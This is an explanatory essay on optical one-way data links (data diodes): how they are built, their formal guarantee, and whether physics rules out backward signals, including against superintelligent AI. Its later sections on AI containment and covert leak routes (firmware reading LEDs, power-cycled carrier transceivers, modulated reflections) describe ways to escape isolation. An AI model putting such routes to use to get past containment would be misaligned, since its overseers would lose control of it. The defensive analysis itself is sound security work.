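# Do physically one-way data links guarantee security against attackers of any intelligence?

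## What an optical one-way link is and what it is used for

A data diode is a network link whose hardware can carry data in one direction only. It is usually optical, with a light source at one end of a glass fibre, a light detector at the other, and no fibre running back. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use data diodes to bring information into classified networks without letting any out. Nuclear power plants use them to send out readings from control systems that nobody outside should be able to tamper with.

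Most network security rests on software, and software has flaws that a skilled enough attacker may find. Defenders of the data diode claim that it avoids this problem because no program can make its light detector emit light. Curt Nilsen, an engineer who built an early diode at a US weapons laboratory, says in Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* that data will not go the other way "unless your photodetector turns itself into a light bulb". If he is right, the same cheap hardware would stop a teenager, a foreign intelligence service and an AI system of any ability. Whether he is right depends on what the hardware prevents.

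The network at the transmitting end of the link is the sending side, and the network at the detecting end is the receiving side. Data crosses from the sending side to the receiving side, which is the permitted direction. The reverse is the blocked direction. At each end, an ordinary computer called a proxy host translates normal network traffic for the link. The diode, the two proxy hosts and their software make up a one-way gateway.

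### The path of one file

Malcolm Stevens worked at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO), the research arm of its defence department. Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, documented a working design down to the individual programs. A file crosses it like this:

1. A user or a script on the sending side gives the file to a program on the sending proxy host. The program waits until no other transfer occupies the link, then takes the next serial number.
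2. The program sends a small packet that announces the transfer: type of data, length, origin, destination, timing and serial number.
3. The file follows as a series of packets, and a second small packet marks the end. A network card turns each packet into electrical pulses, and a transceiver (a combined transmitter and receiver) turns the pulses into flashes from a light-emitting diode.
4. The flashes travel down the fibre to the transceiver on the receiving side, where an optical sensor turns them back into electrical pulses.
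5. On the receiving proxy host, the announcement packet triggers a program that collects the rest. It can place the file in a temporary directory for later delivery to the recipient, and it writes the details to a log.

Nothing in this sequence travels back, so the sending proxy host has no record of whether the file arrived. Stevens used gaps in the logged serial numbers to identify missing files. A program on the receiving side lists the gaps, and a person takes the list to the sending side, where another program resends the missing files from stored copies. He ruled out sending the list electronically because that could create a covert channel, an unintended path for information.

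### Why an ordinary connection fails

Most network traffic runs over TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, which opens every connection with a handshake. The first computer sends a request, the second replies, and the first confirms the reply. Data normally starts to move only after this exchange, and the receiving computer then keeps sending back acknowledgements to confirm that the data has arrived. Across a diode, the handshake stops after the first message because the reply would have to travel in the blocked direction.

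Diodes therefore use UDP, the User Datagram Protocol, which sends each packet without waiting for a response and does not resend lost packets. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) traced nearly all packet loss on their link to receiving programs that processed packets too slowly. Since the receiving side cannot request a repeat, designers send extra data in advance. In Nilsen's patent on the Sandia device, *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*, the sending computer transmits everything at least twice, and a loudspeaker on the receiving computer sounds a warning if both copies contain errors. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends each group of 100 packets twice by default. It finishes with a digest, a short fingerprint of the whole transmission, which the receiving program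 compares with a digest of the data it received.

The applications at either end still use TCP, so the gateway has to simulate a normal connection for them. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes how this works in SCADA systems, the networks that supervise industrial equipment. Software on each side of the link imitates the handshake and acknowledgements that the local machines require. This creates two separate TCP connections, one on each side, with a stream of one-way packets between them. Messages from the server on the receiving side do not enter the link.

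A one-way link also prevents normal address lookup. On a local Ethernet network, a computer sending to an internet address must first find the hardware address of the machine that holds it. It does this with the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP), broadcasting a request to which that machine replies. The reply cannot cross a one-way link, so Story and den Besten typed the receiving machine's address into the sending machine's table by hand. Their own programs can also avoid the lookup by sending to a broadcast address, which reaches every machine on the link (in this case just one).

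The transceiver can also be a problem. Makers build transceivers for two-way links, with one port for outgoing light and one for incoming, and many stop working when no light comes in. Without a return fibre, the sending transceiver doesn't detect the steady incoming signal, called the carrier, so it shuts down the outgoing direction that the designer wanted to keep.

### Two builds from shop parts

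Stevens solved the carrier problem with a third transceiver, which only shines light into the receive port of the sending transceiver. Adding it was cheaper than modifying the sending transceiver and kept every component an off-the-shelf product. He also needed the other two transceivers, two Ethernet cards, a power supply and some cable. He assumed that each network already had a spare workstation to use as a proxy host. The two cards give the link its own small network, away from other traffic that might collide with the packets.

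In his account, the essential feature of the diode is that no cable runs from the receiving side's transmit port to the sending side's receive port, which anyone can check by looking. He also warned against transceivers that use a single fibre for both directions, because they have no separate return cable to leave out.

Twenty-seven years later, the method has barely changed. Story and den Besten, of Clark University and the Dutch Ministry of Defence, followed the instructions of an open-source project. They bought a passive optical splitter and two TP-Link media converters, small boxes that join copper gigabit Ethernet to fibre. The parts cost about $70 on Amazon in spring 2025. The splitter sends some of the light from the sending converter to the receiving converter and the rest back to the sending converter's own receive port. This loop replaces the third transceiver. Without it, autonegotiation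 (the exchange in which two Ethernet devices agree on common settings) fails and no data moves. Finally, they covered the receiving converter's transmit port with electrical tape.

In both builds the receiving side still has a light source, but in one it has no fibre attached and in the other it is covered with tape. Nilsen's design is stricter and puts a transmitter on the sending computer and only a detector on the receiving one. So "data diode" covers both devices that lack the means to send backwards and devices that have the means but no path. The physics of each needs separate treatment.

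All of these differ from a firewall, the usual barrier between networks. A firewall's hardware can carry data in both directions, and its software applies rules to decide which packets may pass. An administrator can write a rule that lets data flow only one way, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the software can take over the firewall and change the rule. Story and den Besten therefore do not count any firewall as a data diode. Stevens pointed to the long public lists of firewall bugs and doubted that anyone could ever assure such a product to a high level of trust. With a diode, an attacker who controls the software on both proxy hosts still has no return path through the link.

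Zero-days, flaws for which no patch exists yet, take time and expertise to find, so attackers have tended to save them for valuable targets. Story and den Besten note that AI is speeding up their discovery, which may expose many more organisations to these attacks.

### Inward and outward links

The same device does two quite different jobs, depending on which end faces the network that needs protection.

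An inward link lets data into the protected network and nothing out, which keeps the network's secrets confidential. The standard example is a classified network that receives mail from an unclassified one. In Stevens's system, an ordinary mail program on the unclassified side passes each message to the diode software, and the software on the classified side passes it to the mail program there. Staff on the classified side can read the message but cannot answer it by the same route. Route Fifty's *Network security's one-way data street* (2005) describes a test of two networks modelled on the US Defense Department's secret and unclassified ones, with a diode from the Australian firm Tenix between them. To move part of a satellite image, the user copied it in the normal way and picked "Transfer to high security network" from an icon on the screen. The picture appeared in a folder on the secret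 network, and the software offered no way to start a transfer in the other direction. Streaming video also worked, which somewhat surprised the testers.

An outward link lets data out of the protected network and nothing in. Its purpose is integrity, which means that nobody alters the system or its data without authority. For example, a reactor's control network sends temperatures and pressures to the company's office network, where engineers can watch the plant but have no means of sending it commands. MITRE's *Directional Network Link*, an entry in a public catalogue of cyber defences, describes this use for safety systems, which outsiders may view but not modify. Stevens also proposed outward links for banks, which could copy selected records to a more accessible system for managers, regulators and customers. He said that both networks should have the same classification, because an outward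 link from a secret network to a public one would leak secrets very efficiently.

The two links match two old rules of computer security. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation published a model of confidentiality in which information may flow from a lower classification to a higher one but never the other way. An inward link enforces this rule in hardware. Story and den Besten point out that if information cannot leave a system, its secrets stay inside even when an attacker has taken the system over. In a 1977 report, Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rule to protect integrity. Information may flow from a more trustworthy system to a less trustworthy one but never back, so that bad data cannot corrupt good data. An outward link enforces this second rule.

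Many networks worth protecting are both more secret and more trustworthy than their neighbours. Biba's rule forbids data from entering such a network, and Bell and LaPadula's forbids data from leaving it. A diode can fully enforce either rule, but a diode that carries any traffic cannot enforce both. For example, mail sent into the classified network may carry a virus, and readings sent out of the reactor may reveal a secret.

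### History, users and prices

Fred Cohen described a "digital diode" in a 1988 research paper. In 1992, Mark Anderson of DSTO was the principal inventor of Starlight, a system that let people on secure computers use insecure networks. DSTO later became DST Group. According to DST Group's history, *Starlight*, the system was licensed to Tenix in 1996, and more than 4,500 devices were in daily use by October 2002. That total appears to cover the whole product family, which included keyboard switches as well as diodes. The users were Australia's defence and foreign affairs departments and others in the United States, Britain, Canada, Singapore and New Zealand.

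American development of the technology began with arms control. Nilsen was working on ways to monitor nuclear material and wanted to give unclassified data to people on both classified and unclassified systems. His patent, filed in November 1996, allows the light source to be a laser, a lightbulb or even a fluorescent lamp. According to Sandia National Laboratories, Owl Computing Technologies first licensed the technology in 1998 and later took an exclusive licence. In the same years, the US Naval Research Laboratory was developing a "data pump", which adds a low-capacity return channel for acknowledgements. Stevens treats the diode as the limiting case of the pump, in which the return channel has zero capacity.

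Defence and nuclear power remain the main users. Story and den Besten report that diodes come up often in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for power plants. Arbit, a Danish maker, advertises a ten-gigabit diode in NATO's product catalogue as accredited for the alliance's top secret material. Ordinary industry has started to follow. The US energy department (DOE, 2022) counted dozens of paying customers in energy, manufacturing, water treatment and defence for Fend, a small Virginia maker that it had funded. The security company OPSWAT bought Fend in December 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *OPSWAT acquires Fend to enhance industrial cybersecurity with data diode technology*, 2024). Official advice is also moving towards one-way hardware. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies issued *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* in January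 2026. According to Ginter's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance*, the principles cover one-way hardware, though Ginter writes for a vendor of such hardware. Diodes are still less widely adopted than other security products. A 2024 industry survey cited by Story and den Besten suggested that a reputation for complexity and cost may be the reason.

Data diodes' reputation for being expensive has some basis. The Tenix diode that Route Fifty tested cost $30,000 in 2005, plus $500 for a switch at each desk. ESTCP, a US defence programme that tests new technology on military bases, wrote in 2021 that diodes often cost more than $100,000 per connection. The reseller CDW listed the Forcepoint Data Diode Security Appliance at $82,293.74 in January 2025. Cheaper devices exist for slower links. In November 2024, Fend charged $4,499 for a model that carries 5 megabits per second and $6,899 for a 15-megabit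 version. Owl Cyber Defense's *7 Myths About Data Diodes* lists a single-purpose unit from $3,200 for bulk orders.

These figures are far higher than the cost of the $70 build or Nilsen's 1990s estimate of under $100 for the hardware in production quantities. The light source, fibre and detector can account for very little of an $80,000 price. Most of the rest presumably pays for the surrounding software, testing, certification and support.

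## What it means for a guarantee not to depend on the attacker's intelligence

The boldest claim for data diodes comes from a vendor. According to OPSWAT's *Can AI-Enabled Malware Bypass Data Diodes?*, no malware, whether or not it uses AI, can get past a diode "without bypassing physics itself". OPSWAT makes this conditional on the data path being physically one-way, the receiving network being properly segmented, and nobody adding a modem, a USB stick or a temporary two-way cable.

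OPSWAT argues that AI malware, however advanced, works in the software layers of a network and needs feedback, which a diode removes. This reasoning does not fully support OPSWAT's conclusion, because software also controls hardware. A program that can switch a lamp or a fan on and off acts on the physical world, and a guarantee against every attacker has to cover those actions too.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, which discusses their research for RAND, an American research institute, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue more generally that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would remain within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They hypothesise that engineers could build reliable safeguards on those limits, but do not claim that perfect defence is possible. A reply to the RAND work, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult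 but we should try*, objects that human attackers have already beaten several of the safeguards it names, including the air gap (the absence of any network connection), which the Stuxnet worm crossed. Both sides can be right, because Stuxnet broke no law of physics and took a route that the air gap did not cover.

The diode's advocates claim that it provides an intelligence-independent guarantee, which few defences aim for. Such a guarantee is a security property that holds for every possible attacker strategy, with no limit on the attacker's skill or computing power.

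### What limits the attacker

To get past a firewall or other ordinary software, an attacker needs enough labour and skill to find a flaw before the maker patches it, and a more capable attacker finds one sooner.

Encryption relies mainly on the attacker's lack of computing power. Stinson (1995), in *Cryptography*, suggests calling a cipher computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least N operations, for some very large N. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Greater intelligence would not make that search feasible, but a good enough mathematician, human or artificial, might find a shortcut, because nobody has proved that the fastest known attack on any cipher in everyday use is the fastest possible.

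Claude Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* examines how secure ciphers are against an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower". Usually they offer very little security. For example, a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Many English phrases will fit 15 intercepted letters, but nearly always only one will fit 50. Shannon's rough rule for the length at which only one possibility remains is the size of the key divided by the redundancy of the language, which measures how predictable its text is. For English and a 256-bit key, this gives about 110 letters. Beyond that length, the message is protected only by the work needed to search for the key.

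Shannon also showed that some ciphers are secure even against an enemy with unlimited computing power. In his smallest example, the message is either "yes" or "no" and the key is a single random digit. With key 0, "yes" becomes 0 and "no" becomes 1. Key 1 reverses this. An enemy who intercepts a 1 cannot tell whether it means "no" under key 0 or "yes" under key 1, because both keys are equally likely. For longer messages, the sender uses a fresh random digit for every digit of the message. This form of the Vernam system is now called the one-time pad. The enemy can list every message of the right length, but the intercepted text doesn't make any of them more likely than it was before. However, the two parties need a secret key as long as everything they will ever send.

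Like the one-time pad, a missing channel protects against an attacker with any amount of computing power, because the attacker receives no information to compute on. But both defences are absolute only under a model's assumptions, which fail if someone steals the pad or the network has a second cable.

### The definition

For a diode, the worst case is an attacker with a foothold on both sides. A hostile program on the receiving side knows a secret, and an accomplice on the sending side wants to learn it. Three letters are enough to state what the link must do:

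- r is a strategy for the receiving side, a complete plan for everything its computers and people do for as long as the link exists.
- s is a strategy for the sending side, including any data it transmits in the hope of provoking a reaction.
- y is the complete record of what the sending side observes through the link.

The link is perfectly one-way if, for every s and y and for any two receiving-side strategies r and r′,

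P(y | s, r) = P(y | s, r′)

The formula means that what the sending side observes has the same probability distribution whatever the receiving side does. The sending side may still observe something, such as noise from its own electronics, but the distribution of that noise is the same whether the receiving side is running a spy program or is switched off. The formula has no term for the attacker's skill because r and s range over every plan anyone could devise.

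The strategy s is included because the sending side can transmit a file, watch for an effect and choose the next file accordingly. Early work on information flow treated a channel as having an input and an output, and *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) extends the theory to such exchanges.

Information theory turns the definition into a number. The mutual information between two quantities is the amount, in bits, that someone learns about one by observing the other. As *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains, a channel's capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of inputs can produce, and Shannon proved that it is the upper limit on reliable transmission. If y has the same distribution for every r, nobody can learn anything about r from y. Writing R and Y for the strategy and the record as random quantities, the capacity of the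 blocked direction is therefore

C = max I(R; Y) = 0

The last step is a standard result called the data-processing inequality. Suppose the accomplice runs some computation on the record and obtains a result Z. That result depends on the receiving side only through the record, so

I(R; Z) ≤ I(R; Y) = 0

By the data processing inequality, computation can make information easier to use but cannot add to it. This holds for every method of analysis, including those nobody has invented yet.

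Capacity can mislead when it is quoted as a long-run average. A link that leaked 256 bits on its first day and nothing afterwards would have an average rate of zero. Moskowitz and Kang warn in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough to judge a covert channel. The formula above avoids this problem because y is the whole record, including the first day.

A short secret can also escape quickly through a logarithmic leak, which *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* treats as safe. In the deterministic systems the paper covers, a leak grows either in proportion to running time or only with its logarithm. A logarithmic leak gains a fixed number of bits each time the running time doubles. At one bit per doubling, leaking a 256-bit key would take 2²⁵⁶ steps. At ten bits per doubling, it would take about 50 million, which a computer can run through in seconds. A perfectly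 one-way link has neither kind of leak.

The definition covers both uses of the diode. For an inward link, it means that the sending side learns none of the protected network's secrets through the link. For an outward link, it means that nothing outsiders do at the far end changes what the protected network observes through the link, so no command can reach the network that way.

### Two older forms of the same idea

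*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines this kind of separation for computer systems and calls it noninterference. It describes a system as an abstract machine that takes commands from users and shows them outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This means that if every command from the first group were deleted from any history of commands and the machine were run again, the second group would see exactly the same output. For a diode, the first group is everyone on the receiving side and the second is everyone on the sending side. SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer worked, credits the theory with providing a formal basis for military systems that handle several levels of classified data.

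Their machine is deterministic, but real optical links are noisy, so *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) restates noninterference with probabilities in place of fixed outputs. For programs that take one secret input and one public input, *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) sets out the proof that a program is noninterferent if and only if its capacity is zero. The same holds for four other measures of leakage, so all five are zero for the same programs, although they may rank two leaky channels differently.

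Shannon's version is perfect secrecy. A cipher has it if the enemy's probabilities for the possible messages are the same after intercepting the ciphertext as before. He proved that this happens exactly when the probability of each ciphertext E is the same for every message M:

P(E | M) = P(E)

Replacing the message with the receiving side's strategy and the ciphertext with the sending side's record turns Shannon's formula into the diode formula. Shannon also considered a purist's objection that the enemy at least learns that someone sent a message. He proposed enciphering a blank whenever there was nothing to send. The diode definition needs no such addition because doing nothing is already one of the receiving side's strategies.

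Shannon could derive perfect secrecy from a random key of sufficient length, but the diode formula only describes what a perfect link would do, so its guarantee holds only if the hardware behaves that way.

Neither guarantee stops an attacker from guessing well. Perfect secrecy leaves the enemy's earlier probabilities unchanged, but those may already be accurate. An analyst might predict next week's troop movements from newspapers and satellite pictures, and a better analyst might do so more precisely. Goguen and Meseguer likewise exclude cases in which users infer secrets from information they are allowed to have. A perfect diode guarantees only that observing the link adds nothing to what the attacker could work out without it.

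### A 256-bit key behind an inward link

With a random key, there is nothing to work out. Suppose a computer in a classified network generates a 256-bit key at random and no copy ever leaves. A hostile program enters through the inward link, hidden in a file, and finds the key. Its accomplice on the sending side can watch the link for years and run any computation on what it observes. The result is still independent of the key, so the chance that the accomplice's guess is right is the sum, over every possible key k, of

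P(key = k) × P(guess = k) = 2⁻²⁵⁶ × P(guess = k)

An attacker has one guess at a 256-bit key that was chosen uniformly at random, and has no information about it. Each possible guess has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of being right, and the probabilities of making each guess add up to one. The overall chance of success is therefore also 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about one in 10⁷⁷, whether the attacker is a teenager or a superintelligence.

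That figure applies when the attacker has no other information about the key. If a file encrypted with that key is already outside, an attacker with unlimited computing power could test every key against the file. The information would have left by another path, so this would not be a failure of the diode.

Now suppose the link leaks one bit a second in the blocked direction. Each bit doubles the accomplice's chance of guessing correctly, and after 256 seconds, just over four minutes, the accomplice has the whole key. Even at one bit an hour, which is too slow for most communication systems, stealing the key would take less than eleven days.

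If there is any leak, the attacker's intelligence matters. Suppose the hostile program can make a faint signal appear or not appear once a second, and the accomplice misreads it 40% of the time. The simplest plan is to repeat each bit and take a majority vote. To be 99% sure of getting the whole key across, the program would need to repeat each bit about 370 times, which takes a little over a day. The channel's capacity is about 0.029 bits a second, so the theoretical minimum for sending the key reliably is about two and a half hours. A more intelligent attacker is more likely to notice the faint signal, and can get closer to that minimum with a better code or raise the capacity with a better detector. None of this helps if the capacity is exactly zero.

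### From the formula to a safe network

The mathematics applies to any link that satisfies the formula. Concluding that an actual network is safe from some particular harm takes four premises:

1. The link as designed carries nothing backwards.
2. The installed device matches the design.
3. The feared harm needs a signal in the blocked direction.
4. No other path carries such a signal.

If all four premises are true, the harm cannot happen, however capable the attacker is. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

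Goguen and Meseguer anticipated two ways such an argument can fail. They warned that proving a design secure is not enough, because someone must also check that the working system follows the design. They also noted that users can presumably get information by means outside the system, and they did not try to model those means. Their method has four stages: finding out what security a community needs, stating it formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model complies. They regarded only the proof as purely mathematical.

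OPSWAT's conditions cover the device and the other paths, but it also matters whether the feared harm needs a return signal, which is easy to overlook. Stealing a key through an inward link requires one, while a hostile program can delete the files on the classified network without reporting back.

An attacker's intelligence can also affect whether the premises are true. A better physicist may know of a physical effect that the designer overlooked. A capable attacker may tamper with the device before delivery, look for a forgotten cable, or switch to sabotage when theft is impossible. The conclusion is therefore independent of intelligence only if the premises remain true whatever the attacker does. Doubts about the premises also accumulate. Someone who is 95% sure of each of the four premises, with independent doubts, should be only about 81% sure that all of them are true.

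The diode still changes the attacker's task considerably, because defenders can check the link itself by examining and measuring a few pieces of hardware.

### The argument that containment is impossible

A well-known result appears to rule out any such guarantee. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. Their proof builds on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program and input.

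Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a test, Harm(R, D), that determines whether running program R on input D would harm humans. Containment, as they define it, means blocking the program when the test predicts harm and allowing it to act otherwise. They then construct a program that would defeat any such test:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Build a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, performs a harmful action.
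3. The new program does harm if and only if T stops.
4. A harm test that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

So no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it will do harm, and containment in their sense is impossible too.

The proof concerns predicting what a program will do, but a diode stops every signal in the blocked direction, so it does not need to predict which ones are harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by definition, because they require the control strategy to let harmless programs act on the world. Yet they rely on isolation in their proof, where they reason that running T cannot hurt anyone because "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". They also discuss complete isolation in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. They object that it would sacrifice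 the benefits of the AI, which does not show that isolation is impossible.

They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. On an ordinary network, "sends a signal to the other side" is such a property, so no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will send one. On the receiving side of a perfect diode, no program can send a signal back through the link, so the property is trivial and there is no need to inspect the code.

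The objection is stronger in the permitted direction. An incoming-file filter that must admit every harmless program and reject every harmful one faces a problem close to the harm test. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests can work, but only with some rate of error. A filter can keep out harmful programs by rejecting all programs, but then it also blocks useful ones. If it tries to separate harmful programs from harmless ones, a more capable attacker is more likely to find its mistakes.

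## Whether physics rules out a signal in the blocked direction

The first premise is that the link as designed carries nothing backwards. Physics allows light to travel through a glass fibre in both directions. A data diode is one-way because its designer left out a light source, a detector or a length of fibre, and software cannot supply the missing part. The premise therefore depends on whether any remaining part can do the missing part's job.

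### Fibre works equally well in both directions

Optical fibre obeys a principle called reciprocity. If light loses half its power going from one end to the other, light travelling the other way along the same path also loses half. The same is true of lenses, connectors and passive splitters. The main exception is a material in a magnetic field.

An experiment on light detectors happens to illustrate the principle. In *Breakdown flash at telecom wavelengths in InGaAs avalanche photodiodes*, Shi, Lim and colleagues (2017) pointed two very sensitive detectors at each other through six metres of fibre and a short air gap. Each detector gave off a faint flash when it fired, and the other sometimes registered it. The probability was 0.44% in one direction and 0.42% in the other, equal within measurement error.

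To send a signal backwards, an attacker needs a light source that the receiving side can vary, a path for the light, and a detector that the sending side can read. Stevens relied on the absence of a return cable and on nobody having replaced the receiving transceiver's detector with a component that can also transmit.

This condition matters because the forward fibre can also carry light backwards. Light emitted into it at the far end will travel back to the transmitter.

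Some commercial diodes enforce the one-way flow in a separate box. BAE Systems' *Data Diode* describes a repeater that sits between two single fibres, detects the light arriving on one and retransmits the signal on the other. Electronics inside the unit set the direction, so a buyer cannot confirm the direction by looking at the cables and has to rely on certification.

### Parts that can do both jobs

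The single-fibre transceivers that Stevens ruled out usually use a different wavelength for each direction. TP-Link (2023) lists one converter that transmits at 1,550 nanometres and receives at 1,310, and another that does the reverse. Joining the two with one fibre makes an ordinary two-way link.

Copper ports are also unsuitable. Gleeson and Donovan, in *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*, built a test diode at ANSTO, the Australian agency that runs the OPAL research reactor. They explain that Ethernet up to 100 megabits per second uses a separate pair of wires for each direction, but cutting one pair may not block the intended direction. Many ports can swap their transmitting and receiving pairs automatically (Auto MDI-X), and nobody can tell by looking which pins will transmit and which will receive. Faster standards use all the pairs in both directions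 at once. When Gleeson and Donovan opened a fibre transceiver, they found a light source and a light sensor with visibly separate circuits.

The converters that Story and den Besten bought for their $70 diode combine copper and fibre. TP-Link's *Gigabit Single-Mode Media Converter* lists the swapping feature for the copper port, so the diode is one-way only in its fibre section.

#### Light sources that detect

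A light-emitting diode (LED) can also detect light, though poorly. Dietz, Yerazunis and Leigh (2003), in *Very Low-Cost Sensing and Communication Using Bidirectional LEDs*, used this to exchange data between two LEDs. Each LED alternated between flashing and sensing. To sense light, a microprocessor charged the LED like a small capacitor and timed how quickly incoming light drained the charge. The link carried about 250 bits per second each way over about three centimetres. Each LED needed one more connection to its microprocessor than a typical indicator light has.

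Kühnapfel, Schneider and colleagues (*LaserShark*, 2021) extended the range to the distance between neighbouring buildings. They aimed a laser at the indicator LEDs of office equipment, where the light produced a small current that the device's firmware could read. To send data out, the firmware flickered the LED, and a telescope with a sensitive detector picked up the flashes. At 25 metres, the link carried 18,200 bits per second inwards and 100,000 outwards. They ran each inward test ten times without any bit errors. At 40 metres, only a circuit with an extra capacitor still worked, at 200 bits per second.

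The attack requires malicious code already in the device's firmware and a clear line of sight to an LED that is not permanently lit. Kühnapfel and colleagues ran all the inward tests indoors for safety, and used a desk telephone's LEDs with a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, for their long-distance work. At 30 centimetres, two real office routers were five and a half times slower than the Raspberry Pi. But the attack needs no change to the target's hardware, and suitable wiring is common. Of 1,394 circuit boards described in the Linux operating system's files, 48% connected LEDs to pins that software can control directly.

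LaserShark's light travelled through open air, so on a network protected by a diode it would bypass the link. It is still relevant to the link itself, because it shows that new firmware can turn an emitter into a receiver where the wiring allows. It is hard to predict which parts will respond. *Oops! Had the silly thing in reverse*, a 2019 paper on optical injection through status LEDs, reports that one LED produced a current at only one of its two terminals, contrary to the initial explanation for such readings.

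The transmitter in a fibre converter normally has a driver circuit that only pushes current out. Firmware cannot read that transmitter as a sensor unless the board has a connection for that.

#### Detectors that emit

Some photodetectors do emit light, though very faintly. Shi and colleagues tested avalanche photodiodes, which register single photons by letting one freed electron set off a cascade of others. Some of these electrons give up their energy as light. Shi and colleagues estimated that at least 0.04 photons came back out of the fibre connector for each detection.

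This is a serious problem for quantum key distribution (QKD), a way of agreeing encryption keys by sending very faint pulses of light, because an eavesdropper could use the flashes to learn what the detector registered. Most experiments on backward light come from QKD research, where researchers assume that the attacker has access to the fibre and can buy any available laser or detector.

Ordinary network receivers, by contrast, operate below the voltage at which a single photon can start a runaway avalanche. *Backflash light characterization to prevent QKD zero-error hacking* (2016) explains that lowering the voltage below that level stops both the avalanche and the flash it produces. Reflection then matters more. *Backflashes in fast-gated avalanche photodiodes in quantum key distribution* (2020) found that light reflected from the detector's surface and the connector dominated the returning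 signal once the detector was no longer sensitive to single photons.

A reflection is the sending side's own light returning to it. If nothing the receiving side does can change the reflection, it carries no information about what that side does, and the link still satisfies the definition of perfectly one-way. The reflection becomes a leak if a program on the receiving side can vary it. A detector's reflectivity can depend slightly on its voltage and temperature, both of which software may influence, so engineers would have to measure whether the reflection stays constant.

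#### Extra parts that keep the link running

Stevens's third transceiver, which supplies the carrier, gives the sending side a working optical input. Gleeson and Donovan warn that this transceiver must sit on the sending side or draw its power from there. If equipment on the receiving side powered it, a hostile program able to switch that equipment off and on could leak secrets one bit at a time by making the sending transceiver's link status go down and up. Stevens suggested powering the third transceiver from the sending side's own network card.

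Story and den Besten's splitter loop removes the power problem, but it connects a working detector on the sending side to the forward fibre. A little of the light reflected at the far end can bounce off the sending transmitter and enter the loop. If each surface reflects 3.5% and the splitter divides light evenly, this twice-reflected light is about 3,000 times weaker than the light that arrives directly (ignoring interference between the two). A hostile program that could change the far reflection by 1% would change the total by about three parts in a million. The converter only detects whether a pulse arrived, so its output would not show such a change. Someone with access to the raw signal might find it by averaging for long enough. Stevens's third transceiver avoids this path because it uses a separate fibre.

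The taped-over transmitter in the $70 build still works. TP-Link's *MC210CS Gigabit Single-Mode Media Converter* gives 1,310 nanometres as the wavelength for both transmitting and receiving, so the sending converter could read that transmitter's light if it arrived. It does not arrive because no fibre runs from the taped port, and the sending converter's receive port is already connected to the splitter. The tape is a useful reminder to staff and blocks stray light, but the missing fibre is the main barrier to a signal.

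### How much light could come back

An Allied Telesis datasheet gives the optical power of a media converter that carries 100 megabits per second over two kilometres of fibre. The transmitter emits at most −14.0 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), or about 40 microwatts. The receiver needs at least −31.8 dBm, or about 0.66 microwatts, to read data reliably. The table compares four sources of backward light with this minimum, ignoring losses in the fibre.

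| Source of backward light | Power reaching the sending end | Compared with the 0.66 microwatts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transmitter with a return fibre | 40 microwatts | 60 times more |
| Sending side's light reflected from a bare fibre end (3.5%) | 1.4 microwatts | twice as much |
| Flashes from a single-photon detector firing 10,000 times a second | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts | 10 billion times less |
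| Heat radiation from a detector at room temperature | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts | over a trillion times less |

The flash figure combines Shi and colleagues' lower bound of 0.04 photons per detection with the rate at which one of their detectors fired in the dark, about 10,000 times a second. The heat figure follows from Planck's law, the formula for the light that warm objects give off. A material that absorbs light of some colour must also emit that colour when warm. An indium gallium arsenide detector, a common type in fibre networks, absorbs wavelengths up to about 1,650 nanometres. At 27°C, it would send about three photons a second in that range into a single-mode fibre, the narrow kind used for long links.

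The receiver needs 0.66 microwatts to read 100 million bits a second with few errors. An attacker who wanted only one bit a second could average the signal over a much longer time. In a receiver limited by random electrical noise, the weakest detectable power falls with the square root of the data rate, so at one bit a second the signal could be 10,000 times weaker, or about 66 trillionths of a watt. The detector flashes would still be a million times too faint. To detect the heat radiation, the receiver would have to average for over 800 million years per bit, with no drift in the electronics.

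Those calculations assume that the sending side has a proper receiver on the forward fibre, but in most designs it has only a transmitter there. For LEDs, the LaserShark results roughly indicate how much light that transmitter could register. Kühnapfel and colleagues delivered between 12 and 58 milliwatts to the target in their distance tests, and even 12 milliwatts is 300 times the full output of the Allied Telesis transmitter. Slower sampling could work with less light, but an ordinary detector's faint emission could not realistically produce a readable current in an LED.

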